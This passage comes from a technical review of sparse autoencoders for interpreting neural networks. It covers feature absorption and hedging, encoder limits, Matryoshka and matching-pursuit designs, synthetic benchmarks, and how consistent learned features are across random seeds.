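where p stands for the parent and c for the child. Both sides have the same components active on the same inputs. Absorption corresponds to a negative λ, which would make the parent's coefficient negative on inputs where the child is much stronger than the parent. The theorem excludes absorption by assuming that such inputs occur. If "dog" and "labrador" are simply on or off, they never do, and the problem from the previous section remains.

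Peng and colleagues also describe what should happen to a family when a dictionary has too few components for it. Suppose every pet in the data is a dog or a cat. The table gives the best directions before scaling to length one.

| Components for the family | Directions | Is one component active on all pets? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 pet + dog + cat | Yes |
| 2 | pet + dog, pet + cat | No |
| 3 | pet, dog, cat | Yes |

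When the dictionary has only two components, "pet" seems to be missing, although both directions still contain it. Peng and colleagues predict that a larger dictionary will recover it. They call the merged directions "molecules". One molecule in a Gemini SAE with 4,096 components mixes the word "transform" with the Transformers franchise and electrical transformers.

### Three tests on embedding models

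The theory predicts that SAEs of different sizes or trained on different data share components, and that large SAEs contain both parents and children. Peng and colleagues tested these predictions on two embedding models, gemini-embedding-2 and llama-embed-nemotron-8b, which turn a whole text into a single vector. They trained TopK SAEs with 512 to 131,072 components on about 90 million embeddings, increasing k from 32 in the smallest SAE to 128 in the two largest.

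For the first test, they paired each SAE's directions one to one with those of each larger SAE, accepting only pairs with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. The table gives the share of each SAE's directions that were matched in all of the larger SAEs.

| Components | Gemini | Nemotron |
|---|---|---|
| 512 | 59.2% | 50.6% |
| 4,096 | 72.6% | 69.4% |
| 32,768 | 48.5% | 38.9% |

About 70% is high, because the SAEs with 4,096 components had to match five larger ones. More frequently active components were more likely to persist, especially in the larger SAEs, as the theory predicts. Some of the losses at 32,768 probably come from randomness in training, since a second Gemini SAE of that size, trained with a different random seed, shared only 54.5% of its directions with the first.

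However, a cosine threshold of 0.7 is lenient. It allows an angle of about 45°, so a direction made of equal parts "dog" and "pet" would count as a match for "dog" alone. The test shows that many directions stay roughly in place as dictionaries grow, but not whether each direction represents one variable or merges several.

For the second test, they trained SAEs with 16,384 components on five collections of text: the full set, the datasets based on Wikipedia, those not based on it, and two groups of datasets chosen at random. Between 26% and 59% of SAE directions matched across collections. For PCA, the share was mostly zero and never above 15%. Some of the collections overlap, which helps both methods.

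PCA is also a weak baseline, because its directions can rotate when the mix of topics changes. Clustering would have been a harder test, because the centres of common topics might well recur across collections too. Still, the matches aren't accidental, since among 16,384 random directions in 3,072 dimensions, the one closest to a given direction typically has a cosine of only about 0.07 with it.

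Agreement between the two embedding models was lower. Peng and colleagues compared activations on the same texts and found that about 11,000 of the 131,072 components in each model's largest SAE matched one in the other at a correlation of 0.7.

The third test used categories with known parents and children: the first one or two letters of 200,000 words, the countries and continents of 69,182 cities, and the taxonomic ranks of 123,495 species. For each category, the researchers used half of the data to choose the single component and threshold that detected it best, and measured the F1 score on the other half. At every level of every hierarchy, the average score was highest with 65,536 or 131,072 components. Larger SAEs have some advantage even on held-out data because they offer more candidate components. No SAE detected the continents reliably until the text included a question about which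 continent the city was in.

The largest Gemini SAE contained 114,762 parent–child pairs, with chains such as food, potatoes and hash browns. Each parent had to be active on roughly 70% or more of its child's inputs, so many parents may be inactive on some of those inputs, as they would be under partial absorption.

All of this evidence comes from embedding models, not from the inner layers of a chat model. An embedding is a final output that summarises a whole text, and search systems typically compare embeddings directly. An inner layer of a chat model produces a separate activation for every token, which later nonlinear layers process further. Peng and colleagues suggest such activations as a natural next test. Leask and colleagues trained their SAEs on activations of this kind, so the two groups' results may differ partly because their models differ.

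### The parent that came back

For some letters, the parent disappeared and then returned, as predicted. For words starting with "a", the best component's F1 score fell as the Gemini SAEs grew and then rose again in the largest ones. The table shows how many words with each two-letter beginning activated the best component for "a".

| Components | k | ah | ab | ap | as |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
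| 512 | 32 | 100% | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 32 | 100% | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 128 | 100% | 95% | 93% | 98% |

At 2,048 components, separate components for "ab", "ap" and "as" had taken over. Each one's direction included part of the "a" direction. For example, if we treat the largest SAE's directions as the true ones, the "ab" component's direction was about 0.85 times the true "ab" direction plus 0.36 times the true "a" direction.

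However, the SAEs in the table differ in k as well as in size. When Peng and colleagues trained smaller SAEs with k = 128, the dip disappeared. The parent was apparently lost because too few components could be active, not because of the dictionary's size. The original curve is therefore weaker evidence than it seemed that parents return with width, but the new result is good evidence that sparsity matters. If "a" and "ab" can both be active, there is less reason to combine them.

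The same explanation could apply to Leask and colleagues' SAEs. The largest had 128 times as many components as the smallest, but the average number active rose only from 35 to 44. If GPT-2 has more active variables than that, we should expect merged directions like the one for Einstein. Shi and colleagues note that absorption also rose with both width and sparsity in the first-letter experiments on Gemma, with average rates reaching about 0.35. They add that these rates depend on three thresholds set by hand.

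A higher k, the number of components active on each input, isn't always better. With 512 components, raising k from 32 to 128 lowered the share of persistent Gemini directions from 59% to 43%. A small dictionary contains only some of the variables, so fewer of its components should be active on each input.

### Too few active components

*Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) studied the effect of k on data generated from five known variables with perpendicular directions. Each variable was active on 40% of inputs, so two were active on average. The first variable was positively correlated with the other four. An SAE with an average of two active components recovered all five directions. A second SAE started at the true solution but was allowed only 1.8 active components on average. Training moved it away from that solution, and the components for the other four variables each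 took on part of the first variable's direction.

This happens because an SAE with too few active components often has to leave out a variable that is present. An active component can reduce the resulting error by including some of the variables that usually accompany it. When the correlation was negative, the four components took on a negative amount of the first variable instead. Negative correlations are common in language. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso give the example of a component for French poetry that contains a little of "not Harry Potter".

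In a larger test with 50 variables, of which an average of 11 were active, the SAEs had an average of 5, 11 or 18 active components. The SAE with 11 found the true directions. The one with 18 mixed some variables together but still got many components right, while the one with 5 got every component wrong.

At 5 active components, the trained SAE had a squared error of 2.73, compared with 4.88 for the true dictionary under the same limit. Researchers often rank SAEs by how well they reconstruct activations at a given sparsity, which in this case would place the trained SAE above the true dictionary.

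The number of active components at the start of training also matters. An SAE that began with too many and gradually came down to 11 still found the right directions, but one that began with too few and came up to 11 kept many wrong ones.

For real models, they needed a way to estimate the right number without knowing the variables. Their measure uses the projections of inputs onto the learned directions. Most components should be inactive on any one input, and the input should have almost no projection onto those inactive components if they are not mixtures. The measure therefore ranks all the projections and takes one from near the middle. In the 50-variable test, it was lowest at the correct value of 11.

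In SAEs with 32,768 components trained on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, it was lowest at about 200 to 250 active components. Simple classifiers that use only a few components also worked best in about that range. Most public SAEs have fewer than 100 active components, so many of them are probably too sparse.

The estimate of 200 to 250 is less certain than the toy result. On layer 5 of the same model, the measure is flat over a long range, and for one type of SAE the minimum was clear only for one choice of rank. There may be no single right number, because at 750 active components some directions seemed purer than at 200 and others seemed more mixed.

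### Too few components

A dictionary with too few components distorts the ones it has, as when the "dog" component shifted towards "labrador", which had no component of its own. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) call this hedging in *Feature Hedging*. They trained an SAE with a single component on two perpendicular variables, v₁ and v₂, each of size 1 when active. Ideally the component would represent only v₁.

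A short calculation shows when it won't. Suppose the component activates exactly when v₁ does. The squared error is smallest when the SAE's offset contains the average amount of v₂ when v₁ is off, and the component adds the difference between that and the average when v₁ is on. The table applies this to the four cases they tested.

| Relation | v₂ active when v₁ is on | v₂ active when v₁ is off | Best amount of v₂ in the component |
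|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 20% | 20% | 0 |
| v₂ requires v₁ | 20% | 0% | +0.2 |
| Positive correlation | 20% | 10% | +0.1 |
| Negative correlation | 10% | 20% | −0.1 |

In the trained SAEs, the mixing had the same sign as in the table. When v₂ was present only if v₁ was, the component contained about a quarter as much of v₂ as of v₁. That is slightly more than in the table, because the real component also responds more strongly when v₂ is present. A stronger sparsity penalty removed the mixing only when the correlation was positive. In that case, a component that contains some of v₂ also activates on v₂ alone, which the penalty discourages.

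Making an SAE narrower to avoid absorption causes more hedging. Absorption requires a component for the child feature, whereas hedging comes from the reconstruction error when the child feature has no component.

To look for hedging in real models, Chanin and colleagues added 64 components to a trained SAE and continued training. If the old components had contained parts of variables they were not supposed to represent, those parts should move to the new components. The researchers measured how far the old components' directions shifted along the new ones, compared with random directions. In SAEs with 128 to 65,536 components trained on Gemma-2-2B, the shift was much larger in narrow SAEs but never reached zero. In one case, the new component responded to stylesheets in web pages, and the old component that changed most responded to "rel", an attribute that pages use when linking to stylesheets.

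Matryoshka SAEs, which the previous section mentioned as a remedy for absorption, also hedge because their innermost dictionaries are very narrow. In a toy hierarchy, giving the inner dictionary a quarter of the usual weight made the absorption and hedging errors nearly cancel. On Gemma-2-2B, reducing the weights of the inner dictionaries improved several benchmark scores, but no single weighting can be right for every family of variables.

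### Whether splitting ever ends

Peng and colleagues' theory implies that splitting stops once the dictionary contains all the variables. Dorrell showed that, without a limit on width, the best dictionary has one component per ray, so splitting can continue endlessly. Both results are correct because they rest on different criteria for judging dictionaries.

The table compares dictionaries for two perpendicular variables whose sizes are independent and uniform between 0 and 1. Each dictionary has directions spread evenly over the quarter-circle between the two variables' directions, and reconstructs every input exactly with at most two active components.

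| Directions | Average sum of the code |
|---|---|
| 2 (the true ones) | 1.000 |
| 3 | 0.805 |
| 5 | 0.775 |
| No limit | 0.765 |

Dorrell's loss includes a penalty on this sum, so each added direction lowers the loss, although by less and less. Peng and colleagues' loss counts only the squared error, which is zero in every row, so extra directions do not lower it. Their definition of a dictionary also excludes these extra directions, because any three directions in a plane are linearly dependent.

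Under the same condition, a dictionary with more components than there are variables must still contain all the true directions if at most K components are active and the reconstruction is exact. This follows from the intersection argument. Since the codes are unique, the other components are never active.

*C²R* (2026) seems to contradict this with a lemma that, for equally good reconstructions, both the penalty on the sum and a TopK limit favour splitting and absorption over the true directions. TopK favours them because a merged component frees one of the k places for another variable. The free place has no use if k is already large enough for every active variable, so the lemma's conclusion about TopK applies when k is too small, which is also when Peng and colleagues saw the parent disappear.

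Training doesn't enforce the condition on linear dependence, so a real TopK SAE could still learn extra directions. While variables are missing from the dictionary, using a spare component to represent one of them lowers the error, whereas using it to add a third direction to the plane does not. Once no variables are missing, the loss no longer favours the true directions over the larger sets in the table.

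## What trained autoencoders find compared with the best solution

A trained SAE can miss the true variables either because the true dictionary doesn't have the lowest loss or because training doesn't reach the lowest loss. The encoder affects both. It limits which codes the SAE can compute, so a dictionary that would be best with ideal codes may not be best with the codes available.

### When only reconstruction counts

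Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, studied an SAE with no sparsity penalty and no offsets, whose encoder is the transpose of its decoder. According to their main theorem, the true directions give the lowest reconstruction error if they form opposite pairs or regular polygons. The SAE then turns a true code z into

ẑ = ReLU(AᵀAz).

The table applies this to the three unit vectors at 120° from earlier sections.

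| True code | Code from the SAE |
|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0) |
| (1, 1, 0) | (0.5, 0.5, 0) |
| (1, 0.5, 0) | (0.75, 0, 0) |

Cui and colleagues call the error in the second row "feature shrinking" and the loss of the second variable in the third row "feature vanishing." The encoder causes both errors here, since non-negative codes with two active variables are unique for this dictionary. In their own example of shrinking, the network causes the error by representing two variables in opposite directions. The variables have strengths 1.0 and 0.8, and the SAE returns 0.2 and 0. The activation contains only the difference, 0.2, so no decoder could have recovered the original strengths.

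The first row shows when this SAE works. If only one variable is active and no two directions have a positive cosine, the ReLU removes all interference. Cui and colleagues proved that the true directions are optimal in the limit of extreme sparsity, where almost every input has at most one active variable. But an m-dimensional space can hold at most 2m directions with no positive cosines between them, so the theorem covers only mild superposition. Their test used 200 variables in 20 dimensions, where the limit is 40, so the theorem doesn't explain why the components responded to fewer variables as the data became sparser.

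They also state that this solution is unique when the SAE has exactly as many components as variables. This is false for four variables whose directions in the plane are (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1). A pair of opposite components reproduces everything along its axis, so two perpendicular pairs reproduce the whole plane whichever way they point. We can turn all four components by 45° and the error is still zero.

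The same two pairs are a counterexample to the main theorem. For the three directions at 120°, an SAE with four components could use these pairs and make no error, while the true dictionary makes errors on the last two rows of the table.

A sparsity penalty would help with the four variables, because an activation whose code sums to 1 with the true components has a code that sums to 1.41 with the turned ones. Cui and colleagues propose a different remedy, weighting the dimensions of the activation unequally in the reconstruction error. Dimensions in which many variables overlap get less weight. The overlap is unknown in practice, so they estimate it from variances. On the 12 layers of the language model Pythia-160M, this raised an automatic interpretability score from 76% to 80% on average. However, the weighting can't restore uniqueness, because a dictionary that reconstructs every activation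 exactly has zero error under any weights.

### Zero loss without recovery

*A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Tang, Saini and colleagues, 2026) drops the assumption that the encoder is the transpose of the decoder. Its theory also covers transcoders, which predict a layer's output from its input, and crosscoders, which reconstruct several layers together. The paper assumes that the variables are independent and so sparse that at most one is active on almost every input. The loss is then approximately a sum with one term per variable, and this sum is zero exactly when the SAE reproduces each true direction when only that direction is present.

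Many SAEs meet that requirement without containing any of the true directions. Tang and colleagues show an example with four true directions in which a trained SAE has almost zero loss, but none of its learned directions match the true ones.

They also study where training might stop. As long as the same components activate on the same inputs, the loss is biconvex, meaning it is convex in the decoder for a fixed encoder and convex in the encoder for a fixed decoder. Biconvex functions can have partial minima, where changing the encoder alone or the decoder alone doesn't reduce the loss.

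For example, take two variables with directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) and an SAE that keeps only its largest activation. Suppose the first component activates equally on both variables and outputs (0.5, 0.5), while the second never activates. The squared error is 0.5 for each variable. No other decoder does better with this encoder, and small changes to the encoder don't reduce the error either. Tang and colleagues proved that whenever an encoder can divide the variables among components so that some component gets more than one, a partial minimum with positive loss exists for that division.

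They use this to explain absorption. If one component can respond to all breeds of dog, one component could instead respond to border collies and another to the other breeds. Unlike the hierarchies in earlier sections, this example treats "dog" as a set of breeds without a direction of its own. A partial minimum is also weaker than a local minimum, since changing both parts of the SAE at once may still lower the loss. The theorem therefore shows where gradient descent might get stuck, but not how often it does.

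Their benchmark, the Linear Representation Bench, has 1,000 variables in 768 dimensions, with about ten active on each input. The SAEs have 16,000 components. BatchTopK works like TopK but fixes the average number of active components over a batch of inputs.

| SAE | Variables recovered | With anchoring | Active components, without anchoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with penalty | 0% | 0% | 2,787 |
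| JumpReLU | 0% | 0% | 1,572 |
| TopK | 84.9% | 87.6% | 54 |
| BatchTopK | 84.8% | 89.4% | 65 |

The ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs had far too many active components, so the comparison says more about their settings than about their designs.

The third column shows the effect of feature anchoring, which adds a penalty that pulls some components towards directions known in advance. In the benchmark these are true directions, and the anchored variables count towards the recovery rate, so part of the small gain comes from supplying the SAE with some of the directions it is meant to find.

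The gain was larger on image embeddings from the model CLIP. Tang and colleagues treated the average embedding of each of 1,000 image classes as a true direction and anchored 30 components. The share of classes with a matching component rose from 0% to 24%, although only 3% of classes were anchored. The anchors may have helped the other components, or a single anchored component could have matched several classes with similar averages.

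### What one layer cannot compute

The encoder that turned (1, 0.5, 0) into (0.75, 0, 0) was the transpose of the decoder, but no one-layer ReLU encoder can recover all codes with two active variables. With the three directions at 120°, the first variable is active everywhere in the plane except the wedge between the other two directions, so it is active over 240°. A ReLU component is active only on one side of a straight line, so it can't cover more than half of the plane.

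*Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt, 2024) proved a general version of this. Suppose there are more variables than dimensions, two or more can be active at once, and the dictionary has restricted isometry, so that exact methods could recover the codes. An encoder that applies one matrix and then a nonlinear function still can't compute all the codes. The matrix produces one number for each component, but these numbers vary in only as many dimensions as the activation has.

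The amortisation gap is the difference between the encoder's codes and the best codes. The name comes from amortised inference, which learns one function for all inputs instead of solving a new problem for each. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026) states that the gap is zero only if the encoder is expressive enough and trained well enough, so a large gap can come from limited expressiveness or inadequate training.

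One can measure the gap between a trained SAE and the best solution by keeping the SAE's dictionary and computing new codes by optimisation. O'Neill and colleagues compared the standard encoder with this method, ordinary sparse coding and encoders with extra layers. Most of their tests used 16 variables in eight dimensions, with three active at a time. The more elaborate methods inferred the codes much more accurately with little extra computation. On GPT-2, encoders with extra layers also gave more interpretable components.

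The theorem is about codes rather than directions, but the two are hard to separate in training because the decoder learns its directions from the codes the encoder produces.

### A training method with a proof

Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs*, proved that a training method can recover all of the directions despite these limits. They first state when the directions are identifiable. Let r be the number of variables. The conditions are:

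- The number of variables active on an input stays bounded as r grows.
- Each variable has a substantial average strength when it is active.
- For any two variables, the share of the first one's inputs that also contain the second is much smaller than 1/√r.
- The directions are nearly perpendicular.

All non-negative factorizations that meet these conditions have approximately the same directions, except that some may split a direction into several. The theorem doesn't assume that r is known, and it allows more variables than dimensions.

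The condition on co-occurrence makes the code matrix nearly invertible. For example, the average of the activations for all texts about tennis would point roughly along the tennis direction, because each other variable is present in only a few of those texts. With 10,000 variables, the limit on co-occurrence is 1%. "Labrador" always occurs with "dog", so that pair violates the condition, as would most pairs of related topics.

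The training method, bias adaptation, replaces the sparsity penalty with a target for how often each component should activate. The algorithm lowers a component's offset if the component activates more often than its target, and raises the offset if the component almost never activates. Gradient descent trains the rest of the SAE on the reconstruction error alone.

The proof covers a simplified version with random Gaussian directions and fixed offsets. It also scales the components' outputs towards zero, which removes the SAE's reconstruction from the gradient, so each component learns independently of the others. With enough components, one starts closer to a given variable than to any other variable. That component activates mostly on inputs that contain the variable, and each update turns it further in the variable's direction.

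This requires a very wide SAE. If p is the target share of inputs, and all activations have codes of length one, the number of components must be roughly

r(1/p)^(1/h²),

where h is the strength the variable reaches on a reasonable share of its inputs. With three equally strong active variables, 1/h² is 3, so a target of 1% requires about a million components per variable. Simulations with ordinary output scales needed only a few per variable. Once a component has learned a variable, that variable disappears from the reconstruction error, and the remaining components move on to others. The proof leaves out this advantage of real training.

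One simulation had 256 variables in 48 dimensions, three active at a time, and 2,048 components. As co-occurrence approached 1/√r, about 6% here, the share of variables recovered fell sharply. In other simulations, variables much rarer than the rest were also harder to recover. Giving groups of components different target frequencies helped, since a component tends to learn variables that occur somewhat less often than its target.

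Chen and colleagues also trained SAEs with 66,000 components on the language model Qwen2.5-1.5B. The grouped method reconstructed activations about as well as TopK at the same sparsity, and its directions were more consistent between runs. SAEs with an ordinary sparsity penalty were even more consistent than the grouped method in three of four comparisons, but they reconstructed activations less well.

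### 3,500 runs without a recovery

When one of two variables never occurs without the other, the objective favours merging them. Plascencia (2026) tested whether SAEs trained on many variables learn such merges in *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, following a protocol from a research agenda by Lionel Levine. The experiment used 256 variables with random directions in 64 dimensions. Each variable was normally on for one input in 32, with a strength between 1 and 2.

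The protocol sorts the variables into 128 pairs and makes a share of the pairs nested, meaning that the second variable can occur only with the first. The 165 settings differ in this share, the penalty λ and the number of components. A run counts as a full recovery if every variable has its own component with a cosine of at least 0.95. It counts as a merge if a component is very close to a combination of two variables and not too close to either one alone.

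Plascencia ran ten of these settings, each from 20 random starting points. Every SAE had a ReLU encoder and trained for 200,000 steps, and every step used all 262,144 training inputs. None of the 200 runs recovered the dictionary or merged a pair. The table shows six of the settings.

| Nested pairs | λ | Components | Variables matched | Median best cosine | Active components | Active variables |
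|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.01 | 256 | 0% | 0.58 | 123 | 8 |
| 50% | 0.0001 | 256 | 0% | 0.47 | 80 | 6 |
| 50% | 0.003 | 256 | 0.5% | 0.73 | 115 | 6 |
| 50% | 0.01 | 256 | 0% | 0.58 | 122 | 6 |
| 100% | 0.01 | 256 | 0% | 0.47 | 115 | 4 |
| 50% | 0.001 | 512 | 3.6% | 0.71 | 120 | 6 |

The squared reconstruction error was at most about a thousandth of the activations' squared length, so these SAEs would have seemed excellent if judged by reconstruction. A random dictionary with 256 directions would have a median best cosine of about 0.35, so training moved the components towards the true variables, but not nearly far enough to recover them. The last two columns overstate the difference somewhat because they count any activation above 10⁻⁸.

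In the best setting with 256 components, doubling the number of training steps only raised the median cosine from 0.727 to 0.729. Training on small random batches, the usual practice, reached a similar result 64 times faster, which made it practical to run all 165 settings. Again, none of the 3,300 runs produced a full recovery or merge. A third of them had only 128 components and so could not have recovered all 256 variables, but even the best setting matched only 4.6% of the variables.

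With cosines this low, most of the components probably mix many variables. The definition of a merge doesn't cover that kind of mixing, so the absence of merges doesn't mean that the components were pure.

### Why this differs from other toy experiments

In the experiments on absorption, small SAEs recovered independent variables perfectly. Plascencia lists several possible reasons why the results differ. Plascencia's setup has four times as many variables as dimensions, with up to eight active on average. It uses a basic SAE, without the methods newer ones use to revive components that never activate. Its criteria are also strict and numerical, whereas other studies often look for qualitative signs of absorption.

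The encoder is another possible cause. Suppose each component measured how far the activation extends along its own true direction. Without nested pairs, the other active variables would add interference with a standard deviation of about 0.54 to a signal between 1 and 2. A threshold of 1 would miss about a fifth of real occurrences, and false alarms would slightly outnumber correct detections. In Chen and colleagues' 256-variable simulation, the signal was four times as large as the interference, compared with 2.8 times on average here.

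A dense code avoids these mistakes. In 64 dimensions, 64 pairs of opposite components reconstruct everything exactly, as two pairs did in the plane. Even at the largest penalty, the true codes would lower the loss by only about 0.16 compared with such pairs, while missing one variable of strength 1 adds about 0.5. With a one-layer encoder, the true dictionary may therefore not have the lowest loss, so these runs don't show that training failed to reach the minimum.

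This is a rough calculation for one simple encoder, and it can't be the whole explanation. When all pairs were nested, fewer variables were active and the interference fell to about 0.39, but recovery was no better. The penalty may also be too weak in every setting. But raising it from 0.003 to 0.01 made the codes slightly denser and the directions worse, so an even larger penalty might not help. To separate these explanations, one could compute ideal codes during training, or start an SAE at the true dictionary and see whether training keeps it there.

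The results are weak evidence about the effect of nesting itself, because the protocol makes a nested child both dependent on its parent and much rarer, occurring on one input in 1,024 instead of one in 32. Nesting every pair also halves the average number of active variables. These effects could mask one another. A fair test would compare nested children with equally rare independent variables, as Plascencia proposes.

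### Matryoshka SAEs

Two newer designs change the training objective or the encoder. A Matryoshka SAE, named after the Russian nesting dolls, orders its components and trains several dictionaries at once, each of which contains the previous one. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, use sizes of 128, 512, 2,048 and 4,096. If x̂ₛ is the reconstruction from the first s components, the loss is

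Σₛ ‖x − x̂ₛ‖²,

plus a sparsity penalty if the encoder needs one. The first 128 components have to reconstruct the activation as well as they can by themselves, which favours common, general variables.

This works against absorption. Suppose the smallest dictionary has a component for "dog" but none for "labrador", and the two true directions are perpendicular with length one. On a text about a labrador, the smallest dictionary has a squared error of 1 if the "dog" component activates and 2 if it doesn't. An ordinary SAE can leave "dog" inactive without this extra error, because its "labrador" component can supply the missing dog direction. The disadvantage is the hedging described in the previous section.

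### Matching-pursuit SAEs

*From Flat to Hierarchical* (Costa, Fel and colleagues, 2025) replaces the one-layer encoder with matching pursuit, an older algorithm for sparse codes. Matching pursuit finds the component whose direction best matches the activation, subtracts that component's contribution, and repeats the search on the remainder. The table applies it to the code (1, 0.5, 0) from the start of this section, the example in which the second variable vanished.

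| Steps | Code |
|---|---|
| 1 | (0.75, 0, 0) |
| 2 | (0.75, 0.38, 0) |
| 4 | (0.94, 0.47, 0) |
| Limit | (1, 0.5, 0) |

The first step gives the same answer as the transposed encoder. The remainder is perpendicular to the first direction, and the second variable can now be detected in it. Repeating the two steps brings the code as close to the true values as we like.

*Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) explains that each step leaves a remainder perpendicular to the direction it has just used, and that the error never rises. Adding steps after training can therefore make the reconstruction more accurate, whereas TopK SAEs often get worse when k changes.

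Costa and colleagues designed their SAE for hierarchies in which parents and children have perpendicular directions but siblings may overlap. They compared it with other SAEs, including a Matryoshka SAE, on artificial data of this kind, and only theirs preserved both patterns in its dictionary.

### A larger benchmark

SynthSAEBench tests these designs on data that resemble a language model more closely. The data have 16,384 variables in 768 dimensions, with 34 active on average. The most common are active for up to 40% of inputs and the rarest for about 0.05%. Two thirds of the variables belong to trees in which a child can be active only when its parent is, siblings are never active together, and a child is stronger when its parent is stronger. Variables in general are also correlated, but more weakly. The overlap between directions is about what Chanin and Garriga-Alonso would expect if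 a model the size of Gemma-2-2B stored a billion variables.

The SAEs had 4,096 components, with 15 to 45 active, and were trained on 200 million activations using five random seeds per setting. The scores measured how closely the learned directions matched the true ones, how well each component detected its best-matching variable (F1), and how much variance the SAE explained.

| SAE | Directions and detection | Reconstruction |
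|---|---|---|
| Matryoshka | Best, with F1 up to about 0.88 | Poor |
| BatchTopK and JumpReLU | Intermediate and similar | Intermediate |
| Matching pursuit | Poor | Best |
| ReLU with penalty | Poor | Poor |

The SAEs ranked in a similar order when the correlations were stronger and when the trees were deeper. But when the variables' strengths varied much more, the ReLU SAE with a penalty matched the true directions best, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso don't know why.

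Even the best SAE scored well below supervised classifiers, which reached an average F1 of 0.974 on the 4,096 most common variables. A simple linear readout can therefore detect these variables accurately if it is trained with labels. Allowing more active components made the SAEs miss fewer occurrences but raise more false alarms, so no setting closed the gap.

The result for matching pursuit is surprising, since its encoder should be more accurate. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso varied the number of dimensions from 256 to 1,536 while keeping the variables the same. With fewer dimensions, the directions overlap more. The other SAEs then explained less variance, while matching pursuit explained more, even though its directions and its detection of variables got worse. They conclude that matching pursuit overfits the overlap between directions, using components that reduce the error even when they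 don't correspond to active variables.

With matching pursuit, a dictionary can reconstruct activations well without containing the true directions. Among 4,096 random directions, the best match for a given activation has a cosine of about 0.22 in 256 dimensions and 0.09 in 1,536. The first step would therefore remove about 5% of the squared error in the smaller space and less than 1% in the larger one, and later steps can keep correcting the errors of earlier ones. A one-layer encoder can't make such corrections because it has to choose all its components at once.

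A better encoder therefore narrows the amortisation gap but can weaken the pressure to learn the true directions. Both gaps have to be closed at the same time, and the benchmark's other results don't distinguish between them. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso attribute the SAEs' failures to their architecture and training, because the data are exactly linear in the variables. But the SAEs have only a quarter as many components as variables, so some of the shortfall may come from hedging and remain even at the lowest possible loss.

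## Testing recovery in real models, where the true variables are unknown

On artificial data, researchers can compare an SAE's directions with the ones that generated the activations. In a language model the true directions are unknown, so researchers test for consequences of recovery instead. The tests discussed above include checking whether components persist across dictionary sizes and datasets, and whether an SAE satisfies the convex-hull condition for an optimum. A more direct test is to retrain the SAE from a different random initialization and check whether the same components return.

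### Retraining with another seed

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two SAEs with 32,768 components each on the output of an MLP layer in Pythia-160M. They used the same eight billion tokens in the same order for both, and changed only the random seed. They paired the components of one SAE with those of the other, one to one, to maximize the average cosine similarity, once for the encoder directions and once for the decoder directions. They counted a component as shared if it had the same partner in both pairings, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each. Only 42% of the components met this standard. For SAEs with 131,072 components trained on Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%.

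More seeds helped only a little. With nine SAEs, about 35% of a typical SAE's components still had no counterpart in any of the other eight. Some of these components had a clear meaning. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Its description scored 0.865 out of 1 in an automatic test, but its partner in the other SAE had a similarity of only 0.10. Paulo and Belrose concluded that an SAE gives a useful decomposition of the activations, not a complete list of the features the model uses.

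Song and colleagues replied that SAEs can be much more consistent than this. They measured consistency by pairing the decoder directions of two runs one to one and averaging the absolute cosines of the pairs. They trained SAEs with 16,384 components on activations from another part of Pythia-160M, using 500 million tokens, and the TopK SAEs scored about 0.80.

The two results differ less than they appear to, because one is an average and the other is the share above a threshold. If half of the components had a cosine of 1 with their partners and the other half had 0.6, the average would be 0.8, but only half would reach 0.7. This doesn't explain the whole gap. Song and colleagues also sorted their pairs by cosine, and the counts imply that between about half and 83% of the pairs reach 0.7.

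Several differences in the set-up probably account for the rest. Song and colleagues didn't require the encoders to agree, their dictionaries were half as large, and they chose the training settings that gave the highest consistency. Paulo and Belrose found that the overlap falls as the dictionary grows and as more components are active, and rises with training time. The effect of training time should have favoured their own SAEs, which were trained on 16 times as many tokens.

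Both groups found that agreement varies widely between components. In the TopK SAEs of Song and colleagues, the rarest components had an average cosine similarity of 0.51 with their partners, compared with 0.96 for the most common. Barez and colleagues report that often fewer than half of the components stay the same across seeds, and they recommend publishing this share alongside the reconstruction loss.

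Researchers disagree about which type of SAE is most stable. Paulo and Belrose found more overlap for SAEs with a ReLU encoder and a sparsity penalty than for TopK SAEs, while Song and colleagues found the opposite. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) compared several types of SAE on GPT-2. They called a component stable if a similar direction appeared in at least 95% of the other runs, and unstable if one appeared in at most 5%.

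| SAE | Active components | Variance explained | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |

The ReLU SAE was by far the most stable, but it also explained the least variance. Choosing an SAE for stability alone could mean choosing one that explains less of the variance.

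### What the unstable components have in common

For their main analysis, Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 TopK SAEs that differed only in seed. The unstable components were active less than half as often as the stable ones, and many responded to fragments of words. Removing unstable components damaged the reconstruction and the model's predictions much less than removing stable ones, even when the researchers removed four times as many unstable components to make up for their lower frequency.

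The unstable components from different runs nevertheless spanned nearly the same subspace. This can happen when the data determine a plane but not a pair of axes within it, as with the circle of weekdays. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced the effect with 100 artificial variables in 32 dimensions. Eighty had their own directions, and the other 20 lay in one plane. The SAEs found the 80 in nearly every run, while the learned directions for the other 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time.

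Those 20 variables had true directions, so a reproducible subspace can still contain variables that the SAE has failed to separate. Gerasimov and colleagues acknowledge that the experiment does not prove that every unstable component in a real model arises this way.

More data doesn't remove the instability. As the training data increased from 10 million to 10 billion tokens, the unstable share fell at first and then levelled off at about 8%.

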